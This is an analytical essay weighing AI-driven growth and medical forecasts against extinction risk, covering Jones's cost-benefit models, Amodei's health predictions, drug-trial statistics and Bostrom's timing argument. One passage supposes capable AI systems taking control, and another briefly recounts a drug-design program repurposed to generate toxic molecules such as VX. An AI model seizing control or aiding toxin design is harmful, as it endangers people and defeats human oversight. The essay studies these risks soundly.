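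The respondents may be wrong. A growth rate of 3.5% is close to that of the postwar boom, and it seems low for a world in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work. None of the respondents has seen such an economy, and a good record in forecasting elections or inflation may not carry over to it. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper by Growiec and Prettner, compares human welfare across scenarios ranging from extinction to post-scarcity rather than making a single prediction. That seems a better way to handle the second premise of the argument from abundance, because it requires anyone who uses it to give each scenario its own probability.

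Academic research on human welfare so far adds little to forecasts of abundance. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies published up to the end of 2024. The expected effect of AI was positive in 55% of the studies that dealt with incomes. However, more than half of all the well-being studies were conceptual, so the 55% figure largely reflects researchers' opinions.

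### Growth and capability in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output per hour worked rose even faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, according to Mutikani's *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

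These figures are weaker evidence of abundance than they look. Quarterly rates fluctuate, and output per hour rose by 2.4% over the full year. Part of the growth also came from building AI. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that strong business investment in the AI build-out and in software helped to push up the latest estimate. The construction of a data centre counts towards output before its computers have made anyone more productive.

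The longer trend is more informative. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% in the previous business cycle. If the faster growth lasted for 25 years, output per hour would be nearly a fifth higher than at the earlier rate. But this cycle began three years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the faster growth.

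The statistics may also miss some of AI's benefits. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites an argument by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that national accounts tend to leave out better quality and saved time. If a free chatbot helps someone fill in a tax form in one hour instead of three, the accounts don't record the two hours saved. Productivity can also dip after a new technology arrives, because firms first have to spend time and money reorganising their work.

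AI's abilities have grown much faster than average income. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science. In November, the evaluation group METR reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete, most of them in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas average income takes 35 years to double at 2% growth.

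Both trends can continue together for a long time. A computer can check a proof in minutes, and nobody needs a factory, a building permit or a volunteer patient to produce one. Most of what poor families lack, such as solid housing, clean water and reliable electricity, requires at least one of these or something equally slow. The Navier–Stokes proof concerns the equations engineers use to model the flow of air and water, but it doesn't make pumps cheaper. In a talk with the same title as the article, Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they are paid more, because the job involves much more than reading scans.

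Rapid progress undermines any forecast that assumes AI will keep failing at a particular task, as Acemoglu's did. It also makes the automation of research, the second step towards explosive growth, more plausible than it was two years ago. But it brings abundance sooner only to the extent that intelligence can remove the remaining bottlenecks. AI might quickly design a better robot, for example, but somebody would still have to build the factory to make it.

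Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because nearly every step has to improve before output can rise sharply, but may bring the dangers forward, because an attacker has to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman only at software would add little to growth, but a malicious user could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Humanity might therefore face much of the risk years before it receives most of the wealth, which is awkward for the argument from abundance.

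### Past promises of abundance

In 1930, during a depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the leading economies would be four to eight times as well off and would work about fifteen hours a week. Americans are now roughly six or seven times as rich as they were then, as he predicted, but working hours have fallen less than he expected. Employees in American companies still average about 34 hours a week.

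Keynes predicted income growth correctly by assuming that capital and technology would keep improving at roughly their past rate. His prediction of a fifteen-hour week depended on what people would choose to do with the money, and he had much less evidence about that. He knew that the desire for what Hirsch later called positional goods might have no limit, but he expected it to matter less than it did. A forecast of AI abundance could fail in the same way, with output rising as promised and people feeling no less pressed for money or time.

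Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear fuel turned out to be cheap, but reactors and power lines were expensive, and American households still pay for the electricity they use. If fuel accounts for 15% of the price of electricity, making it free lowers the bill by at most 15%. Strauss's reasoning was sound for one part of the cost, but he applied it to the whole, an error that the bottleneck models help forecasters avoid. In the same speech, he correctly predicted that the next generation would have fast and safe air travel.

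Experts have often been too cautious as well. In the early 1980s, consultants told the telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 mobile phone users in the United States by 2000. The actual number was more than 100 million. For years the International Energy Agency projected that the growth of solar power would level off, while panels kept getting cheaper and installations kept rising. These forecasters underestimated how cheap and common a single product would become. Growth in the economy as a whole hardly changed, even when nearly everyone had a mobile phone. This record suggests that AI may well become very cheap, but that alone would not make everything else cheap.

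Growth has sped up before, though. For most of history, average incomes barely rose from one century to the next. The Industrial Revolution then brought the steady growth that economists now treat as normal. A careful forecaster in 1750 who relied on the past record would not have predicted it.

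## Can cures and longer lives be forecast?

The argument from abundance depends more on health than on income. People who would gain little from more income still get cancer and grow old, and the prospect of much longer lives can justify accepting more risk than extra consumption can. Health also needs a separate forecast because medical research depends on slow physical steps. Researchers have to wait for cells to divide, and a trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years.

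### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei makes the most specific forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he predicts 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten years. That period begins once developers have "powerful AI", by which he means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The results he lists include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he used no rigorous method and that the details will almost certainly be wrong.

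Amodei infers the tenfold speed-up from how biology has advanced so far. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living cells, drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. A much larger number of talented researchers should make such discoveries sooner, and could pursue many at once. Amodei doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

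This argument about discovery is reasonable, but it is based only on ideas that worked. Nobody knows how many others seemed just as promising until an experiment refuted them, and testing more ideas takes more experiments.

The forecast also depends on what human scientists would achieve in a century without AI, which Amodei seems to overestimate. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which faster laboratory work would not repeat.

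The lifespan claim depends even more on the baseline. Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025) reports that Amodei reasoned in January 2025 that if doubling the average lifespan would take 100 years, and AI can do a century of biology in five to ten, then doubling it in five to ten years is "not at all crazy". He thinks a century would be enough because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. But most of that rise came from saving children, as he acknowledges. If a third of babies die at birth and everyone else lives to 60, the average lifespan is 40. Saving all the babies raises the average to 60 without any adult living longer. Medicine cannot repeat that gain in a country where almost all children already survive.

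### From an idea to a treated patient

A new drug usually starts with a target, such as a protein that plays a part in the disease. Chemists design a candidate molecule that acts on the target, then test it in cells and animals. Phase I trials mainly check whether people can take the drug safely, Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials confirm this in a large group. If regulators approve it, the company still has to manufacture the drug and health services have to deliver it. The whole process can take 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

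| Step | Usual record | With AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | 12 to 18 months at one company |
| Animal tests | poor guide to results in people | computer models might replace some |
| Phase I | 47% of drugs pass | 75% to 90% pass |
| Phase II | 28% pass | no clear improvement |
| Phase III | 55% pass | too few results to judge |
| Approval | 92% pass | too few results to judge |
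| Manufacture and delivery | varies widely | little evidence |

The usual pass rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which covers 2014 to 2023. Multiplying them gives a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. The company in the first row is Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI. Its times for 22 drug candidates come from BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

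On these figures, Insilico saves between one and three years per drug. The trials take much longer than that, and they are getting slower. Clinical development lasted ten years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Amodei puts the regulatory path at seven to eight years. Enrolling patients alone took 16.3 months, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. On an aggressive timetable, Amodei's list would come true by 2036 at the latest. If development keeps taking ten years, a drug must enter human trials now to reach patients by then.

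Faster discovery may also lengthen the queue for clinical trials. If AI lets laboratories design candidate treatments twice as fast, but hospitals cannot enrol more patients, the extra candidates will have to wait.

Delivery can take longest of all. Doctors have had a measles vaccine since 1963, yet the disease still kills around 100,000 people a year.

### Why Phase II matters most

AI-designed drugs do unusually well in Phase I trials. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer research, puts their success rate at 80 to 90%. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports 75% for small companies whose use of AI the institute had verified. This may be because AI designs better molecules, but *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most of these programmes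 deal with well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and Roland found that AI-assisted programmes did no better at this stage than comparable ones. BioSpace reports a more favourable comparison by the data firm PitchBook, with a 40% success rate for AI companies against an industry average of 29%, but the AI companies had completed only ten trials. If four of the ten succeeded, drugs with the ordinary 28% chance of success would do at least as well by luck about 30% of the time.

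Raising the Phase I pass rate from 47% to 75%, with everything else unchanged, lifts a drug's overall chance of reaching patients from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be valuable, but about nine in ten drugs would still fail. If AI could raise the pass rate to 90% in all three phases, two thirds would reach patients. The promised health gains therefore depend mainly on whether AI can learn to predict which drugs work in people.

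Existing programs can predict drug approvals with some success. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model that, given one drug that won approval and one that did not, ranks the approved drug higher about four times in five. The model relies partly on results from earlier trials, so it cannot replace those trials.

### The most advanced drugs

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the furthest along of the drugs with a strong claim to an AI origin. The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it with physics simulations and machine learning, and the drug maker Takeda bought it. In two Phase III trials with 693 and 1,108 adults, 33% and 25% of patients on the drug had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against about 1% on placebo, according to PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in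 Plaque Psoriasis* (2026). It also beat deucravacitinib, an approved drug with the same target, by 36.5% to 13.9%, according to the trial's principal investigator in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026). Takeda recorded serious medical events in 3.0% of patients on the drug and under 1% on placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

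This is strong evidence that computers can help chemists design a better molecule. It is weaker evidence that computers can help find new biology, because researchers already knew that blocking this target helps against psoriasis.

Insilico's rentosertib is a harder test, since AI also chose the target. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) describes a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 in those on placebo. But each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, and the trial was too short to show whether anyone would live longer. Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in its Phase III trial in September,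 more than five years after it picked the molecule (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

Other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics abandoned its candidate for the nerve disease ALS after an early trial, as Bilodeau notes.

The number of new drugs is another check on the forecast. Companies launched 79 worldwide in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five years. A tenfold speed-up would mean almost 800 a year if new drugs were no better than today's. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* shows that annual FDA approvals only doubled in about two decades, from an average of 25 in 2000–2010 to around 50 in 2018–2024. Amodei expects the new drugs to be much better than today's, so his forecast could come true with fewer than 800 a year.

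### Could trials be shorter?

Amodei's best answer to the ten-year wait is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Suppose 30% of patients recover without treatment. To show reliably that a drug raises this to 35%, researchers need about 1,400 patients in each group. If the drug raises it to 60%, about 40 in each group are enough. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious, and they cleared the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within about nine months. Amodei thinks a year from start to finish could become normal for very good drugs.

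A large benefit does not make rare harms easier to find, though. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Doctors may accept that uncertainty for someone with months to live, but are unlikely to accept it for a healthy person taking an anti-ageing pill for decades.

Trials can also become faster without AI. In a platform trial, several drugs share the same clinics and placebo group. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes that such a trial can finish Phases II and III in 37 months instead of the usual 6.7 years. That would save about three and a half years, more than Insilico saves by choosing candidates faster.

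### Curing diseases and slowing ageing

Curing every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country. Most people who die of cancer are old, and someone cured of it at 78 can still die of a stroke at 81.

A simple model shows why. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, a pattern named after the mathematician Benjamin Gompertz. If a group of 30-year-olds has a risk of one in 1,000 this year, what age will half of them reach?

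| Change from age 30 onwards | Age that half will reach |
|---|---|
| none | 77 |
| risk falls by a fifth at every age (roughly a cure for all cancer) | 80 |
| risk falls by nine tenths at every age | 104 |
| risk doubles every 16 years instead of every 8 | 109 |
| risk doubles every 29 years instead of every 8 | 150 |

Even if medicine removed 90% of the risk of death at every age, most people would still die long before 150. For most people to reach that age, medicine would have to slow ageing itself to less than a third of its present pace.

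The evidence that human lifespan can be extended comes from animals. Amodei cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. Results in rodents often fail to carry over to people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* traced 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and found that 20% led to human trials. Of 83 drug therapies with a known outcome, only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the same use without major caveats. The success rate may differ for drugs that target ageing, but no trial has yet shown that a drug makes healthy people live longer by slowing ageing.

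A longevity trial would take decades if researchers had to wait for healthy participants to die. Amodei thinks the most important need may therefore be reliable biomarkers, such as a blood test that shows within months whether someone is ageing more slowly. In June 2026, he urged regulators to prepare standards for such substitute measures. These measures can mislead. In the late 1980s, researchers gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known danger sign. The patients' heartbeats improved, but more of them died than in the placebo group. Researchers can confirm that a biomarker predicts lifespan only by waiting to see how long people live. Nobody alive today can turn 150 before the late 2050s, so a lifespan of 150 years can't be confirmed by 2036.

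Amodei also mentions "escape velocity", the idea that each treatment only needs to keep a person alive until the next one arrives. A 70-year-old who gains ten years from the first drug might live to receive a better one. People alive today could then benefit without a complete cure for ageing, but every treatment would have to arrive in time, and Amodei says escape velocity may not be biologically possible.

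### Would specialised AI be enough?

Hassabis prefers specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which would be a safer route to cures if they could provide most of them. Much of the clinical evidence so far comes from such tools. For example, the Insilico team's *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how AI built for drug discovery took rentosertib from target to candidate in about 18 months.

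Breast screening provides better evidence. Gommers and colleagues published a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using a specialised image-reading system detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the system cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the group screened with the system, though that difference could be due to chance, and the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

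General-purpose language models have also had impressive results. In a 2025 Microsoft study, MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates such models to diagnose patients, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed about 85% of very hard cases, compared with about 20% for physicians, who had to work without reference materials. Real patients may leave out symptoms or refuse tests, so the study shows skill at diagnosis but does not yet show that the system improves health.

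Amodei doubts that narrow tools could deliver a century of progress in a decade. A program that only analyses data is limited to what biologists have already collected, much of which is noisy or incomplete. He wants a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments, direct people or laboratory robots to run them, and invent new instruments. The history of CRISPR supports him, because nobody could have known to build a specialised tool for adapting a bacterial defence to edit genes until someone saw that this was possible.

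Specialised AI can also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reversed a drug-design program to select for toxic molecules, and within six hours it had generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. But somebody would still have to make the poison, and a program of this kind is very unlikely to escape human control.

A virtual biologist also need not be a superintelligence. Developers could apply general models of roughly late-2026 ability to medicine, alongside specialised tools, without making them much more capable. Both these models and a superintelligence would need evidence from patients, although a superintelligence might need less. For many particular diseases, superintelligence may therefore add only a modest benefit. The benefit could be much larger for ageing, where researchers do not yet know what to measure, but the promise of longer lives also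 has the least evidence.

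## How much extinction risk is greater wealth worth?

Even if the forecasts of abundance come true, someone must still judge how much extinction risk that wealth is worth. Charles Jones calculated this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. He found that people who go on valuing extra wealth as they get richer should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become vastly richer, while those who lose interest in it faster should accept only a few percent. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones wanted to find out which assumptions matter most, and he stresses that his results are neither predictions nor advice.

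### The value of a year of life

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, not the sum for which anyone would sell their life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth roughly six years of consumption.

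Jones's formula for this ratio is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c). Here c is a person's yearly consumption, u(c) is the welfare they get from a year at that level, with being dead set at zero, and u′(c) is the welfare they would get from one more unit of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts welfare into money, and dividing by c converts money into years of consumption. The ratio is well above one because the last $1,000 a person spends adds much less to their life than the first, which buys food.

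### When to switch AI off

In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Once society switches the AI off, growth stops and people keep the living standard they have reached.

Call the growth rate g and the yearly risk δ. One more year of AI raises consumption by gc, which adds g × c × u′(c) to welfare. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c). The size of the population and the length of the future multiply both the gain and the loss, so they cancel out. Society should switch AI off at the consumption level c\* where the two are equal:

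δ × u(c\*) = g × c\* × u′(c\*), and therefore v(c\*) = g/δ.

At today's living standard, the first year of AI is worth 0.10 years of consumption. A year of life is worth six years of consumption (v = 6), so a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 0.06 years. The gain is larger than the loss, so society should switch AI on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with further growth, and they should stop when v reaches 10%/1% = 10, where the expected loss equals the gain.

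How soon that happens depends on how fast the marginal utility of consumption falls. Economists often describe this with a single number, γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before.

With log utility and today's consumption set at 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, when consumption has risen 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 33%.

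If γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7. In that case, society should run the AI for only 4.5 years, which would raise consumption by 57% at a 4% risk of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of 6. In the first year of AI, the expected loss would be 0.12 years of consumption and the gain from growth only 0.10, so society should never use it, whether γ is 1 or 2. For people with log utility, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none.

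Jones describes the two risk rates as "completely made up", and no measurement exists to replace them. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10% within a decade is equivalent to a little over 1% a year, which is in the range where the answer changes most. The growth rate of 10% is also optimistic. The first year of AI is worth the danger only if the yearly risk is below one-sixth of the growth rate, or 1.7% for growth of 10%. The AI specialists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 5.3% growth if AI progresses rapidly, which would lower the limit to 0.9%, and the economists' 3.5% would lower it to 0.6%.

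### Why infinite wealth buys so little

When γ is 2, Jones's formula for welfare is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Welfare never rises above 7 however rich people become, so economists call this utility bounded, unlike log utility, which has no upper limit.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Welfare with log utility | Welfare with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10 | 6.98 |
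| infinite | infinite | 7 |

Suppose pressing a button would either give everyone infinite consumption or kill everyone. With γ at 2, success raises welfare from 6 to 7 and failure lowers it from 6 to 0. The gamble breaks even when 7 × (1 − risk) = 6, which is a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. With log utility (γ = 1), any risk short of certain death is acceptable. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, which is one reason he prefers values of γ above 1. In a 2025 talk, he said that people in rich countries do not need a fourth flat-screen television and would gain more from extra years in which to enjoy what they have.

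Most estimates of γ from people's behaviour are above 1, according to Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The blogger harsimony uses 1.5 as a typical value in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024). But such estimates come from ordinary choices, such as how people spread their spending over time, and nobody knows whether the same number describes how people feel about extinction. Growiec and Prettner, who use the same kind of formula, call this "uncharted territory".

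An advocate of abundance could also object to the ceiling on welfare. If welfare today is 6 and the maximum is 7, the average American already has six sevenths of the best life money could ever buy. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) cites Philip Trammell's observation that an infinitely rich person today can probably live better than one could a thousand years ago, because there are now more things to buy, including medicines. AI might invent goods that raise the ceiling again. This seems to be the best reply based on wealth alone, but it relies on products that nobody can yet describe.

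The curve with γ = 2 also fails for very poor people. It gives negative welfare to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that they would be better off dead. Billions of people consume less than that and want to go on living. Jones's numbers therefore apply to the average American, and he notes that poorer people, who gain more from growth, may accept more risk.

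### Cutoffs for a single gamble

Jones's second model is closer to the actual choice. In it, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and any extinction happens immediately. If society declines, consumption still grows by 2% a year. About 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years.

In the model, each year counts for about 2% less than the one before. With γ at 2, total welfare over all future years is 325 without AI, 342 if AI raises growth to 10%, and 350 if AI immediately brings infinite consumption, which Jones calls a singularity. The risk cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%, for fast growth and 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%, for a singularity. The singularity cutoff is half the 14% for the button because ordinary growth would eventually deliver half of the discounted gain.

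The table gives the cutoffs for several values of γ. The row for γ = 1.5 uses Jones's formula with harsimony's typical value, and the other rows are Jones's own results.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

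Elon Musk's estimate of a 10% or 20% chance that AI will end humanity exceeds both wealth-only cutoffs at γ = 2. Someone who accepts that estimate can justify going ahead only by assuming a lower γ or counting a benefit other than wealth.

Longer life is such a benefit. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff for fast growth rises from 4.9% to 29%, and the cutoff for a singularity from 7.1% to 30%. Wealth contributes little to these figures, since by the same formula, halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of 26%.

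Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Each increase in consumption improves a life less than the last, but a year of life saved from cancer is worth as much as a year lost to AI. If AI cut a person's yearly risk of ordinary death from 1% to 0.5% and added a 0.3% risk of extinction, that person's total risk would fall to 0.8%. Nick Bostrom's 2026 model also compares years of life gained with years lost.

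However, halving mortality would extend life much less in reality than it does in the model. Jones assumes that people of all ages face the same risk of death, so halving it doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Real death rates double roughly every eight years of adult life, so halving them at every age would add only about eight years, or roughly 10%. If life expectancy in the model rises by 10% instead of doubling, the cutoff for fast growth is about 9%. To justify a 29% risk at γ = 2, AI would have to slow ageing itself, which is the medical promise with the least evidence.

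### Benefits and dangers in the same worlds

Jones also points out that the benefits and the danger are correlated. Growth of 10% a year probably requires machines that outperform people at research and planning, and those machines are also the ones that might be able to take control. If AI remains a modest office tool, it will neither kill everyone nor make everyone rich. So someone who doubts that AI will become capable enough to be dangerous should usually doubt the promised abundance too.

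Ignoring this link can make a bad gamble look acceptable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes powerful and brings a singularity with a 10% risk of extinction, and that otherwise nothing changes. Total welfare would average 320 with the gamble, compared with 325 without it. Yet the gamble would seem to pass the test, because the overall extinction risk is 5%, below the 7.1% cutoff. That cutoff applies only when survivors are certain to get the singularity, and here they have only about an even chance of it. The cutoff should instead be compared with the 10% risk in the world where AI is powerful.

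The correlation between wealth and danger isn't perfect. Marc Andreessen's view that AI will be very capable but have no wish to harm anyone is consistent, though it needs a separate argument about how such systems will behave. AI could also bring the danger without the wealth, as in Jones's example of an AI that is superhuman only at software.

### Other assumptions

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people would consider extinction much worse. If a tenth of humanity died, more than seven billion people would remain to rebuild and raise children. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this attitude evolved because reproduction can make up for individual deaths but not for the death of everyone at once. Jones acknowledges that treating the two cases differently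 could lower his cutoffs.

Giving the future almost as much weight as the present can raise or lower the cutoff, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points and keeps γ at 2, the cutoff for a singularity alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%.

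Part of the reason is that this calculation keeps the birth rate the same. With fewer deaths, the population grows faster forever, and Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. With so little discounting, the future with AI is worth 11 times as much as the future without it. Jones also tried a version where the number of births each year is fixed and lives become twice as long. The population then only doubles, and the cutoff is 50%.

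In the main formula, fewer deaths and more births have the same effect, so harsimony tested what happens if AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The cutoff was 52%. It fell to 36% when each additional person counted for less than the one before, and to 8% when the value of each additional person declined faster. The very high cutoffs therefore depend on the disputed view that creating additional happy people can compensate for a risk to everyone alive. They offer weak support to advocates who appeal only to the interests of people living now.

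The cutoffs are also too low because Jones's models assume that humanity faces no extinction risk if it declines AI, although nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". If AI removed an immediate 3% chance of extinction, the cutoff for a singularity at γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to about 10%.

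### Growth without AI, and time for safety

In the first model, the economy grows only while AI is running. Houlden changed this by letting it grow by 2% a year when AI is off. With 10% growth from AI, a 1% yearly risk and nearly log utility, the optimal time to run AI then falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, society should never switch AI on, which eliminates the 4.5 years in Jones's version. The results change because AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that would have become richer anyway. The change matters much less if AI brings 30% growth.

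Houlden also added safety progress, so society can wait to switch AI on while the yearly risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a five-year pause lowers it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. The original post, from April 2024, reported that people with a γ of 2 or 3 should not pause at all, which was odd because they gain the least from getting rich sooner.

In August 2025, Houlden announced that the result came from a coding error. The program had found the best choice among nearby options instead of the best overall. With the code corrected, pausing is worthwhile for these people too, though the post still displays the old table. The corrected result supports caution only if the pause is used to reduce the risk, because Houlden assumes that the risk falls during a pause and warns that this would take investment in safety research.

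### What reducing the risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American economic output per head (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next 20 years, that would justify spending up to about 5% of output a year, provided the money removed the whole risk. Jones counts only people alive today. For comparison, he estimates the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

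Jones then models spending that only partly works. In his main case, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output removes half of that removable part. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year for a decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

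The main result is inconsistent with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at his $10 million per life. The mismatch apparently arises because the model compares the value of a life with one year's spending instead of all ten. The simulations use the same method, so their average is probably too high as well.

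A simpler calculation avoids this problem. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years that would cost about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. In Jones's main case, it would lower the chance by only about 0.03 points. The first few hundred billion dollars might achieve much more than he assumes, because the most promising safety research would presumably get money first. But nobody has measured how much risk such spending removes.

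## Does the prospect of much longer lives justify high risk?

Jones found that longer lives can justify far more risk than extra wealth can. Bostrom (2026) calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, under his simplest assumptions, launching superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people now alive even if it had a 96% chance of killing them all. But this result assumes waiting would not make AI safer. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, then under his other assumptions it is better to wait until the risk has fallen to about 19%.

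### Surgery and Russian roulette

Critics such as Hunt and Yampolskiy have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play roulette goes home unharmed, but humanity has no such option. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He answers the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is equally true. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will be fatal anyway, and a successful operation would bring many years of better health.

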